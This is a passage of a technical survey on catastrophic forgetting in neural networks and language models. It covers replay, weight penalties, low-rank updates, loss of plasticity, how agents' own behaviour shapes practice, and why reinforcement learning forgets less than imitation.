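Old examples take up room in the batch, so a model with replay share r needs 1/(1 − r) times as many steps to train on the same amount of new material. Training takes 1% more steps when r is 1%, 47% more when r is 32%, and twice as many when r is 50%.

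Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying general text can improve a model's performance on the new task, which may make up for some of the extra training that replay requires. In models with 150 million weights, the best share of replayed text helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as many new examples. In models with 8 billion weights, replay raised success at web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. The benefit was largest when the target material had been rare in earlier training, and it disappeared when the model had already seen most of that material.

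*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combines replay with a change to the update rule. After several ordinary steps, the method moves the weights only part of the way from their starting values to the values those steps reached. This favours weights at which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions, so that a step on one batch is less likely to harm performance on another. The paper reports better retention and learning at every model size it tested, with negligible extra computation.

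Replay can't fully make up for adding material late. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares models whose pretraining included a specialized domain with models trained on that domain only afterwards. The models trained on it early performed better at every replay setting.

### Replay from the model's own samples

A developer may no longer have the old training data, particularly for a model that another company released. But a language model can generate text resembling its training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 2 million weights in turn on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model lost each earlier skill. When they repeated the experiment, they froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled examples of the earlier tasks from the copy, and mixed these into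 the training data. The model then forgot none of the earlier tasks.

Marek and colleagues got nearly the same result with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model of 1 billion weights already trained as a chat assistant. Given only the marker that begins a text, the model produced passages like those in pretraining, such as the opening of a medical paper, a retelling of Cinderella and a piece of Python code. The researchers then fine-tuned it on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalizing any change in its predictions on these passages. Its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge hardly fell. The penalty worked equally well on another model's pretraining text. But when they trained the model to predict that text in the usual way, it forgot more than with no replay, perhaps because it had to learn the new text as well as Verilog.

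Random samples tend to miss rare skills. If one passage in 100,000 involves database queries, a set of 10,000 passages has about a 90% chance of containing none. A developer can ask the model for examples of specific skills, but someone must first list the skills that matter.

Marek and colleagues also found a case in which replay can't prevent forgetting. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, and a small model trained for long enough approaches that limit. They pretrained two models on English and Spanish, each with 6 million weights, using 20 tokens per weight for the first and 17,000 for the second, then trained both further on Spanish. With a penalty on changed predictions, the first improved its Spanish without losing English, but the second could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. This matters for deployed models because some developers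 train small ones on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run.

### Penalties on important weights

Another approach needs no old examples during the new training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, slowed down learning on the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

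L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after the old training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates the weight's importance from how sharply the network's predictions on the old task change when the weight changes. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls harder on important weights.

In the two-weight network, this works if the network learns task A first. A's input is (1, 0), so only the first weight is important. The penalty holds that weight at 1 and leaves the second free to move to −cos t/sin t, which solves both tasks.

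If B comes first, the penalty works badly. B depends on a combination of the two weights, but the penalty treats them separately and holds both near zero. With t at 45 degrees and λ at 2, the penalty halves the error on B from 0.71 to 0.35, but the network also learns A only halfway, with an output of 0.5 instead of 1. This happens even though some weights solve both tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied elastic weight consolidation to handwritten digits and a series of Atari games. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that the full Atari system also recognized which game it was playing, had game-specific settings and kept separate stores of experience, so its success is hard to credit to the penalty alone. On a similar series of games, Rolnick and colleagues found that CLEAR did significantly better than elastic weight consolidation, although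 CLEAR wasn't told when the game changed. On some games, an agent with no protection earned more total reward than the one with the penalty because it recovered its old performance so quickly.

### Low-rank and sparse updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapted model uses

W + UV

where U has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and V has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can delete the addition at any time and get the old model back exactly, so LoRA cannot erase a skill from the original weights.

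But while the addition is in place, it also changes the model's outputs on old tasks, and nothing in the new task's loss discourages that. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. They used the same very low learning rate for every method, which may have disadvantaged LoRA, since it usually needs a higher one. Still, the result shows that training fewer numbers doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

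Sparse updates instead aim to train only weights that the old skills don't use. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a network with memory layers, which contain a large table of slots and read only a few of them for each input. The method ranks the slots with a formula from document search, which favours slots that the new examples use often and other text uses rarely, and trains only the top-ranked ones. On factual questions, this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA.

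*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models pretrained without them. With sparse updates, the models learned new facts quickly and with minimal forgetting. With ordinary fine-tuning, they learned little and became much worse at school mathematics problems. In both papers the models learn facts, which may fit in a few slots more easily than a skill such as planning, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent's skills.

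### Loss of plasticity

Penalties and frozen weights protect old skills by restricting what new training can change. Even without these restrictions, earlier training can make a network worse at learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. One cause is that some hidden units end up outputting zero for every input. Their gradients are then zero too, so further training doesn't revive them, and the network has fewer working units for the next task.

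Loss of plasticity could limit how many skills an agent accumulates even if it forgets nothing. If an agent gains five skills in its first round of training and each later round adds 2% fewer than the one before, its total approaches 5/0.02, or 250 skills, however long it trains.

This loss of adaptability doesn't seem to be universal. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the field, reports that two common techniques, weight decay and the normalization of values between layers, substantially reduce it. The essay adds that some researchers think the loss results from the abrupt switches between tasks in experiments, and that networks would stay adaptable if their tasks changed gradually. Weight decay therefore helps a network learn new skills but slowly erodes unused ones.

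The essay argues that large language models would be impossible to train if either kind of interference were severe, because developers train them in several very different stages. It attributes much of this resistance to interference to size, as the gradients of different tasks overlap less in wider networks. The success of training in stages is good evidence that large models can keep learning, but weaker evidence that they retain unused skills, because developers often mix old material into later stages and usually check only the abilities they care about.

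### What developers do in practice

Two technical reports from December 2025 describe nearly opposite training methods. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and search, all from the same pretrained model. The specialists then generated examples for training a single final model, which scored only slightly below them. Finally, DeepSeek trained this model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together in one stage of reinforcement learning, which closed the gap. According to the report, merging the stages avoided the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training.

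The chip company Nvidia instead ran its stages in sequence. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of 8 and 14 billion weights first on human preferences, then in turn on instruction following, mathematics, programming contests and software repair. They report that later stages rarely lowered earlier results and sometimes raised them. Over the whole sequence, the 14-billion-weight model rose from 81.1% to 83.3% on a mathematics competition and from 76.0% to 77.0% on a broad test of knowledge.

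They attribute the result partly to reinforcement learning itself and partly to how they planned the stages. They trained general skills before specialized ones, and the stages' rewards had much in common, since accuracy and brevity help on nearly every task. They also avoided reusing one stage's questions in another. When they left mathematics questions in the human-preference stage, the score on the mathematics competition fell by 2%.

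The next version moved partway towards mixing. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) still trained the model in sequence but covered many more kinds of task, and some scores dropped along the way. They repaired these losses by training the current model to match the best intermediate version in each area. They also trained compatible tasks together in a single stage.

Replay is also part of ordinary practice. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with public training data. The replay data combined some of the original training data with new answers and reasoning from the unmodified model.

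The DeepSeek and Nvidia models differ in size, data and starting point, so comparing their scores can't show which recipe forgets less. All of these developers still treat forgetting as a problem they can manage by how they arrange training. Their methods protect only skills that someone thought to include in the data or the tests.

### Why an agent with limited capacity should forget

Yueyang Liu and colleagues argue that forgetting is not always a loss. In a monograph summarized in Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?*, they say that a system with limited memory and computing power should discard what it is unlikely to need and save its capacity for knowledge that stays useful.

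In one simulation, agents classified handwritten digits while the task kept changing. One agent could keep a million past examples and another only a thousand, but they did equally well on tasks that never came back. A third agent, whose network the researchers periodically reset, kept up even on recurring tasks if each lasted long enough for it to relearn. Under tighter limits on computing, the agents with larger memories became worse at learning new tasks.

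Rolnick and colleagues write that old skills can do harm if the actions available to an agent change. Rehearsing its old choices then teaches it the wrong ones, and it may need to forget some skills selectively.

This changes the earlier calculation, in which a skill is worth keeping if its expected gain, p × g, exceeds what the agent gives up to keep it, c. With spare capacity, c is close to zero and almost any skill is worth keeping. When capacity is full, c includes the value of whatever else the agent could have stored in the same space. The agent then does best, roughly, by ranking skills by p × g per unit of capacity and keeping those at the top. General skills rank high because they are often useful. The agent may have to drop a narrow skill with a 2% chance of use, even if it would have been worth keeping in a larger network.

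Rehearsal time can impose a similar limit. If, for example, each skill needs 0.01% of all training to stay intact, an agent with 10,000 skills has no time left to learn another. This assumes that each skill must be practised separately, but a single passage of ordinary text can exercise reading, grammar, reasoning and factual knowledge together. The limit is therefore most likely to affect narrow skills that share little with anything else the agent practises. Thede and colleagues' method saves further time by rehearsing mainly what the model has begun to lose.

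## How an agent's own behaviour decides which skills it practises

In reinforcement learning, an agent trains on situations that its own actions led to, whereas a model trained on examples supplied by a developer has no effect on which examples come next. A robot that can't open a drawer gets no practice at picking up what is inside. A skill can therefore fade from disuse even when the task hasn't changed and still requires that skill.

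### The loop between actions and training

An agent's policy is the rule, computed by its network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training goes round a loop: the policy chooses actions, the actions lead to new situations, the rewards that follow determine a gradient, and the gradient changes the policy. Roughly, one step moves the weights in the direction

Σ v(s) × g(s)

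The sum runs over all situations s, where v(s) is the share of its time that the agent currently spends in s, and g(s) is the change to the weights that would improve its choices there. If the agent never reaches a situation, v(s) is zero and that situation contributes nothing to the step. The other terms can still change the weights the agent would use there.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, give a simple formula for the result. If training adds missing abilities at a rate a and loses existing ones at a rate f, the share it masters levels off at

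a ÷ (a + f)

Suppose an agent loses 1% of a skill per round of training. If every attempt calls for the skill, the agent also regains 10% of whatever is missing each round, and its mastery settles at 91%. If only one attempt in ten gets far enough to call for the skill, the agent regains 1% of what is missing each round, and its mastery settles at 50%. At one attempt in a hundred, it settles at 9%.

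A toy task from Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, shows the loop in a policy with two weights. An agent walks right to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Its input is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and its chance of stepping right is

σ(w × input + b)

where w and b are the weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The agent starts out trained only on the walk home, so it has learned to step left. Practising the walk out raises the number inside the brackets for the input −c. It also raises the number for the input c, by (1 − c²)/(1 + c²) times as much, which makes the agent more likely to step the wrong way on the walk home.

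The table shows the effect on an agent that at first steps left 98% of the time on the walk home, then practises only the walk out until it steps right 90% of the time there.

| c | Spillover onto the walk home | Chance of stepping left on the walk home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 19% |

In Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments, agents likewise forgot more when c was small. They also forgot more when the apple was further away, because they were less likely to reach it early in training and start practising the walk home.

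### Skills lost before the agent needs them again

Wołczyk and colleagues describe two ways this can happen in larger tasks. An agent may know the later part of a task but not the earlier part, and lose the later skills while it learns the earlier ones. Or it may know the whole task fairly well but rarely get far, because small errors add up. An agent that handles each decision correctly 99% of the time gets through 300 decisions in a row only 5% of the time.

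They found the second problem in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. They started with a network that earlier researchers had trained on 115 billion moves to imitate a rule-based program. The network rarely left the first level of the dungeon, so further training at first gave it almost no practice on the deeper levels. The table gives average scores.

| Training | Score |
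| --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5,218 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 647 |
| The same with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| The same with continued imitation of stored games | 7,610 |
| The same with a penalty for departing from the original policy | 10,588 |

Reinforcement learning without protection against forgetting destroyed most of the network's abilities, while the best protected agent doubled the previous record for neural networks in this version of the game. Forgetting may not explain the whole gap, because Wołczyk and colleagues also switched off a bonus for varied behaviour in the protected agents.

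The two best methods protected different skills. The penalty applied only in situations the agent was currently meeting. Early in training these never included Sokoban, a block-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, so agents with the penalty struggled to keep their ability to solve it. Agents that imitated stored games kept practising the puzzle whether or not they reached it. Solving it brings no immediate reward, which also makes an unprotected agent more likely to lose the skill, even though the equipment it unlocks helps later.

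Wołczyk and colleagues observed the first problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with a sequence of rooms. They trained an agent on Room 7 and everything after it, then started it in Room 1. The agent took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7 again, and by then its success rate there had dropped considerably. Practice recovered some, but not all, of the loss. Training with stored examples or elastic weight consolidation kept the success rate in Room 7 close to its original level.

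In the third experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one attempt. The agent had already mastered the last two stages. Without protection against forgetting, it learned the full sequence no faster than an untrained network, while an agent that also imitated 10,000 stored examples completed all four stages 80% of the time. Even 100 examples preserved most of the benefit.

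Wołczyk and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing the order and number of stages. They scored the benefit of earlier training on a scale where 0 means the agent learned no faster than an untrained network and 1 is the maximum. On the wall task, the benefit was 0.18 when one unfamiliar stage came first and 0.00 when four did, though the uncertainty was large. With stored examples, it was above 0.9 in both cases. When the familiar stages came first, so that the agent practised them from the start, it forgot nothing.

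A benefit of zero would count as erasure, but the result depended on the network's design. In three-layer networks, performance on the familiar stages still fell to zero at first but recovered fairly quickly.

Wołczyk and colleagues did not test networks with more than a billion weights. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) tested similar remedies on OpenVLA, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. After a million steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, OpenVLA succeeded 75% of the time in familiar settings and 64% in altered ones. Adding a penalty for departing from a model trained on demonstrations raised these figures to 93% and 77%, about what ordinary training reached after two million steps.

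This is weaker evidence about forgetting than it may seem. Poyarkov and colleagues froze the main network and trained a LoRA adapter that began at zero, so the penalty may have helped mainly by teaching the demonstrated behaviour. When they trained an agent that began with that behaviour and had no penalty, it improved from 82% to 87% in familiar settings and from 62% to 69% in altered ones, with no sign of the collapse seen in NetHack.

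### Interference between parts of one game

Learning the later part of a task can also damage the earlier part. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) studied an agent whose score in Montezuma's Revenge stopped rising at 6,600. The agent had plenty of stored experience from beyond that point, but they concluded that it couldn't learn from this experience without getting worse at the earlier rooms.

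To test this, they trained a second agent, with its own weights, that began every game where the first had stalled. It reached scores as high as 14,500. Across all the Atari games they tried, the second agent improved on the first by a median of 25%. Training the original agent for twice as long raised scores by only 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network raised them by 7.4%. But the second agent also spent all its practice on the later part of the game, so separate weights may not account for the whole improvement.

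Fedus and colleagues then divided games into segments by score, trained an agent on one segment, and measured how its prediction errors changed on the others. In Pong, training on one segment usually reduced errors on all of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased errors on the other four. Breakout also showed interference, and training on later segments harmed predictions on earlier ones more than the reverse.

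An agent that gets worse at the opening rooms will fail there more often, and those failures give it the practice it needs to recover. This may delay its progress for a long time, but the agent is unlikely to lose the opening skills permanently. It gets no such practice at skills needed only in the last rooms, because it no longer reaches those rooms.

### When success ends practice

Language-model agents can stop training on a task once they master it. Many reinforcement learning methods give the model several attempts at each task and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, all the rewards equal the average and the task contributes no gradient. This usually corrects itself, because training resumes when the agent starts to fail again. With eight attempts per group, 57% of groups contain a failure once the success rate falls to 90%.

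Liu and colleagues removed that safeguard. They trained two coding agents, with 4 and 9 billion weights, to fix software bugs, and permanently dropped a task the first time an agent succeeded in all eight attempts at it. By step 450, they had dropped 48% of the original tasks from the smaller agent's training.

They then tested both agents on 900 of the tasks each had stopped practising. The smaller agent's average reward fell from between 0.95 and 0.97 at step 350 to about 0.85 at step 500. The larger agent's reward fell by at most 0.013. Some of the smaller agent's drop came from badly formatted output, which scored −1. On one set of 300 tasks, the number of attempts that ended early for such reasons rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. This increase could explain at most 0.04 of the 0.10 drop on that set.

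These runs did not use weight decay, so it can't have caused the loss. The agents kept fixing other bugs throughout, but this closely related practice did not fully protect the smaller agent. Liu and colleagues' running score counted every dropped task as solved, so it could not show the decline. The comparison covers one run at each size, so the larger agent's advantage needs confirmation.

*Agentic-OPD* follows a search agent through 500 training steps, using 100 saved copies. The final copy solved 2,808 test questions, while at least three copies solved each of 4,553 questions. Requiring three successes excludes some lucky answers, though three out of 100 is still a low threshold. The paper also uses older copies as teachers on questions where they do better than the current model. In three models, this raised average accuracy on a set of search tests by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points, which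 suggests that the models could still learn something useful from their older copies.

### Old opponents and old skills

In a competitive game, the opponent's play also affects which skills an agent practises. Developers often use self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), on its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, uses rock-paper-scissors to show how this can fail. An agent that favours rock learns to play paper to beat its current self, then scissors, then rock again. It keeps beating its latest version without getting better overall, because it forgets how to beat each strategy once its opponents stop using that strategy.

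The agent's own preferences can make this worse. Some StarCraft strategies are easier to improve than others, so ordinary training concentrates on them. The others then look less and less effective because the agent has stopped developing them.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the remedy, a league of opponents that included frozen copies of earlier players. The league grew to almost 900 players over 44 days of training. In some of their matches, the main agents met opponents in proportion to how often those opponents beat them. If three old players win 5%, 15% and 60% of their games against an agent, the first gets 6% of these matches. If the agent forgets how to counter that player and starts losing to it 45% of the time, the player's share rises to 38%, so the agent gets more practice at the skill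 it lost.

The league also contained agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones, and a penalty kept each agent's play close to a policy learned from human games. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against its past versions. Agents trained by plain self-play were highly rated but forgot more than agents trained against a mixture of old opponents. A league preserves only the skills that at least one of its opponents tests, and developers have to store those opponents and keep training agents against them.

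### How long old experience stays in training

The learning algorithm determines how long an agent keeps training on a situation after leaving it. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) compared three algorithms on simulated parking. The agents learned perpendicular parking, two kinds of diagonal parking and parallel parking in turn, with 500,000 steps on each.

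PPO trains on the current policy's actions and then discards them. SAC stores its last million steps in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. Drama learns a model of its surroundings and trains a PPO agent on experience the model generates.

PPO and Drama quickly lost the ability to park perpendicularly once the task changed. SAC's replay buffer delayed this loss but did not prevent it. SAC kept the ability until about step 1.25 million, when a quarter of the data in its buffer still came from perpendicular parking. By step 1.5 million none of it did, and SAC lost the ability too.

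With PPO, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points between the end of practice on each task and the end of the whole sequence. Elastic weight consolidation reduced this drop to 76 points at best. When Nolle and colleagues chose a task at random for each attempt, all three algorithms learned the four tasks about as well as when they trained on each one separately. As in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, the order of training caused the forgetting.

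Drama's failure suggests that a world model doesn't protect a skill if the agent uses the model only to practise the current task. The study tested one algorithm of each type, with three to five runs each, so its broader conclusion that algorithms with replay buffers resist forgetting better is tentative.

### Could an agent choose to practise?

If an agent's actions influence which situations it trains on, it could in principle practise a skill it expects to need, and so keep it. To do this, it would have to foresee that it would otherwise lose the skill. It would usually also have to accept a lower reward in the meantime, because practising takes time away from the current task.

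The cost in reward is a serious obstacle, because reinforcement learning discourages whatever lowers reward. Suppose an agent earns 0.3 on attempts it uses for practice and 0.8 on the rest. If it practises with probability x, the gradient on its preference for practising is

x(1 − x) × (0.3 − 0.8)

This is always negative, so the agent practises less and less. If the algorithm compares each attempt with the overall average, it also discourages every action in the practice attempts, including those that make up the skill. Practice is easier to sustain when it doesn't worsen the agent's performance, for instance when an agent can do a web-research task equally well by writing database queries.

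Researchers have avoided this conflict by making improvement itself the agent's objective. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach, push, place and stack. In 10% of its attempts, the agent tests itself and estimates how much its success rate on each kind of goal has recently changed. If that change is P, and there are N kinds of goal, it chooses each kind with probability

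ε/N + (1 − ε) × |P| ÷ Σ|P|

The first term guarantees every skill some practice. The second gives more practice to skills where success is changing, whether rising or falling. Suppose ε is 0.4 and two of the four skills are steady, while success has risen by 30 points on the third and fallen by 20 on the fourth. The falling skill gets 34% of the practice and each steady one gets 10%.

In one run by Colas and colleagues, the agent's success at placing a cube fell partway through training, and it responded by practising that skill more. The researchers couldn't produce forgetting on demand, so for a controlled test they simulated a sensor fault that shifted the apparent position of one cube. Their agents regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 attempts, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose goals at random. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement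 Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, describes several other agents that use the same principle.

Such agents react to a loss after it happens and don't predict which skills they will need. They also test each skill less often as skills accumulate. With 1,000 skills and 10% of attempts set aside for tests, an agent tests each skill once per 10,000 attempts, and it needs several tests to notice a decline.

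Training an agent only on the most instructive situations can also make it forget skills. *RECALL* (2026) fine-tunes robot-control models on demonstrations of how to recover from difficult situations the models got themselves into. Training on these demonstrations alone caused severe forgetting, because they covered too little of what the models already did well. Mixing in the old data preserved the earlier skills.

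No agent in these experiments decides, without a built-in rule, to practise an unused skill because it expects to need it later. To test for this directly, researchers could tell some agents about a future task, let the agents' choices affect their training, and check whether they retained the relevant skill better than agents that had no warning.

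## Why reinforcement learning often changes a pretrained agent less than imitation

An agent that trains on its own actions can lose skills it gets no chance to practise. But this kind of training also limits how far each update moves the agent's behaviour, which may be one reason Nvidia's developers saw little forgetting across successive stages of reinforcement learning. The main alternative is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers or movements from people or another model. In direct comparisons, imitation usually damages old skills more, though researchers disagree about how much damage reinforcement learning does.

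### Measuring a change in behaviour

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and π(y) the probability after training. Then

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y) ÷ π(y))

The sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows when a common response becomes rare. Swapping the two distributions gives a different quantity, KL(π ‖ π₀), which grows when a rare response becomes common.

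Suppose a model can answer a question by either of two correct methods, or get it wrong. The table shows two ways of raising its success rate from 50% to 98%.

| | Usual correct method | Rare correct method | Wrong answer | KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.2% | 9.8% | 2% | 1.27 |
| After imitation | 1% | 97% | 2% | 3.17 |

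The second row is based on the assumption that reinforcement learning multiplies the probabilities of both correct methods by the same factor. In practice it would increase the probability of the usual method somewhat more, because the model tries that method more often. The demonstrations for imitation always used the rare method, so the model stopped using its usual method even though it already worked.

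### What each method reinforces

Imitation moves the weights in the direction

E[∇ log π(a|s)], with s and a taken from the demonstrations

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the usual kind for language models, moves them in the direction

E[A(s,a) × ∇ log π(a|s)], with s and a taken from the agent's own behaviour

Here E is an average, s is a situation, a is an action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average.

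The network gives each possible action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a demonstration contains an action to which the network gives probability p, imitation raises that action's score in proportion to 1 − p. Reinforcement learning changes the score, on average, in proportion to p × A, because the agent tries the action only a fraction p of the time. Here A is the action's advantage, which measures how much better it does than the agent's average. For an action with a probability of 0.1% and an advantage of 1, these values are 0.999 for imitation and 0.001 for reinforcement learning.

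Imitation therefore changes the agent most where the demonstrated action was least likely, while reinforcement learning mostly changes how often the agent does things it already does. This also makes reinforcement learning bad at teaching entirely new behavior, because an agent can't earn a reward for an action it never tries.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on four new tasks. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and the robot model OpenVLA to pick up a can. To measure forgetting, they gave the language model six unrelated tests, including ones on general knowledge and programming, and had the robot open and close drawers.

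Gentler training causes less forgetting but also less learning, so comparing single runs can mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings, and compared the best old-task scores each method achieved at the same level of new-task performance. As the new skill improved, old-task scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with imitation, most sharply in mathematics, where small gains came with large losses. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed the same trade-off when they learned chemistry by imitation.

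The researchers needed far more runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a miniature version of the experiment. A three-layer network learned to recognize items of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It answered the second question with a digit, and any odd digit counted as correct for an odd image, and any even digit for an even one, so the task had many equally good solutions. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it got at clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each kind of change explained.

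| Change during the new training | Variation in forgetting explained |
| --- | --- |
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task | 96% |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) on the new task | 93% |
| Movement of the weights, adjusted for importance | 58% |
| Change in hidden units | 52–55% |
| Movement of the weights, unadjusted | 34% |

In the language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 71%. The modest figure for importance-adjusted movement is surprising because the curvature formula for forgetting uses almost the same quantity. But that formula holds only for small movements, and importance estimates that treat each weight separately miss interactions between weights.

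Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on how far training moves a network from its original behaviour, whichever training method is used. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which way of answering the digit task correctly every time was closest to the network's original behaviour, and trained a network to imitate it. That network forgot less than networks trained by reinforcement learning. Another network, trained to imitate the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, forgot roughly as little as the network it imitated.

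Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which ordinary imitation doesn't do. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers tried a version that trained only on the model's own correct answers. It preserved old skills about as well as the full method. A method that contrasted right and wrong answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as imitation.

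There is also a mathematical reason to expect small changes. Suppose the original model succeeds with probability p. Among policies that always succeed, the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) drops the failures and keeps the successful responses in their original proportions. Its distance from the original model is

−ln p

This distance is 0.7 for a model that succeeds half the time, 1.6 at a success rate of 20%, and 4.6 at 1%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the closest successful policy, under conditions that neural networks don't fully meet. The protection against forgetting might weaken when a model rarely succeeds at a task, because even the closest successful policy is then far from its current behaviour.

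Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a large change on the new task should disrupt old ones.

### How fresh the data must be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model was trained on one of three tasks, then tested on the other two, mathematics and two sets of safety questions. The table gives results for the 8-billion-weight Llama model. Each cell shows the change on the trained task, followed by the average change on the others, both in percentage points.

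| Trained task | Imitation of a larger model | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, while REINFORCE, an older method, uses the reward directly. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO on most of the tasks, but like GRPO, it forgot far less than imitation did. Chen and colleagues also removed the usual KL divergence penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. This made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They therefore attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, meaning responses that the current model itself produced.

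Reinforcement learning often changes a pretrained agent less than imitation does, which runs against a common expectation. Imitation minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), where π* is the ideal policy, while reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π ‖ π*). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the first takes its samples from the target and the second from the model being trained. The first measure heavily penalizes a model for missing anything the target does, so imitation might seem better at preserving a wide range of behaviour.

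Chen and colleagues used a simulation with bell curves to explain the discrepancy. When the model was a single curve covering the old behaviour, it had to stretch or move to cover the new one. The model lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour under imitation and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. When the model had two curves, it lost 0.12 under imitation, while reinforcement learning moved the spare curve to the new behaviour and left the old behaviour nearly intact. A pretrained language model already has many kinds of behaviour, so the two-curve case is probably closer to practice.

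Training on answers from a slightly earlier version of the model can still limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained a model to imitate its own correct answers, generating new ones at the start of each pass through the questions. It did as well on the new task as a model trained by ordinary imitation, with little or no forgetting. When all the answers came from the model as it was before training, forgetting was severe.

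That last result seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*. Correct answers from the original model follow exactly the distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues identify mathematically as closest, so training on them should do little harm. The model may have overfitted to a limited sample of answers. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same performance on the new task, even after five times as many passes through the data. They also report that KL divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting.

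### Robots that learn one task after another

The strongest evidence of retention comes from Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*. They used GRPO and LoRA to train a version of OpenVLA with 7 billion weights on one simulated robot task after another, without rehearsal or a penalty on changes to its weights. The table shows success rates on three sets of five tasks. Forgetting is averaged over the earlier tasks, and a negative value means the model improved on them.

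| Task set | Before training | After all five in turn | After training on all five together | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| libero-spatial | 56.9% | 81.2% | 85.8% | 0.3 |
| libero-object | 55.6% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 1.0 |
| libero-long-horizon | 83.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% | −2.4 |

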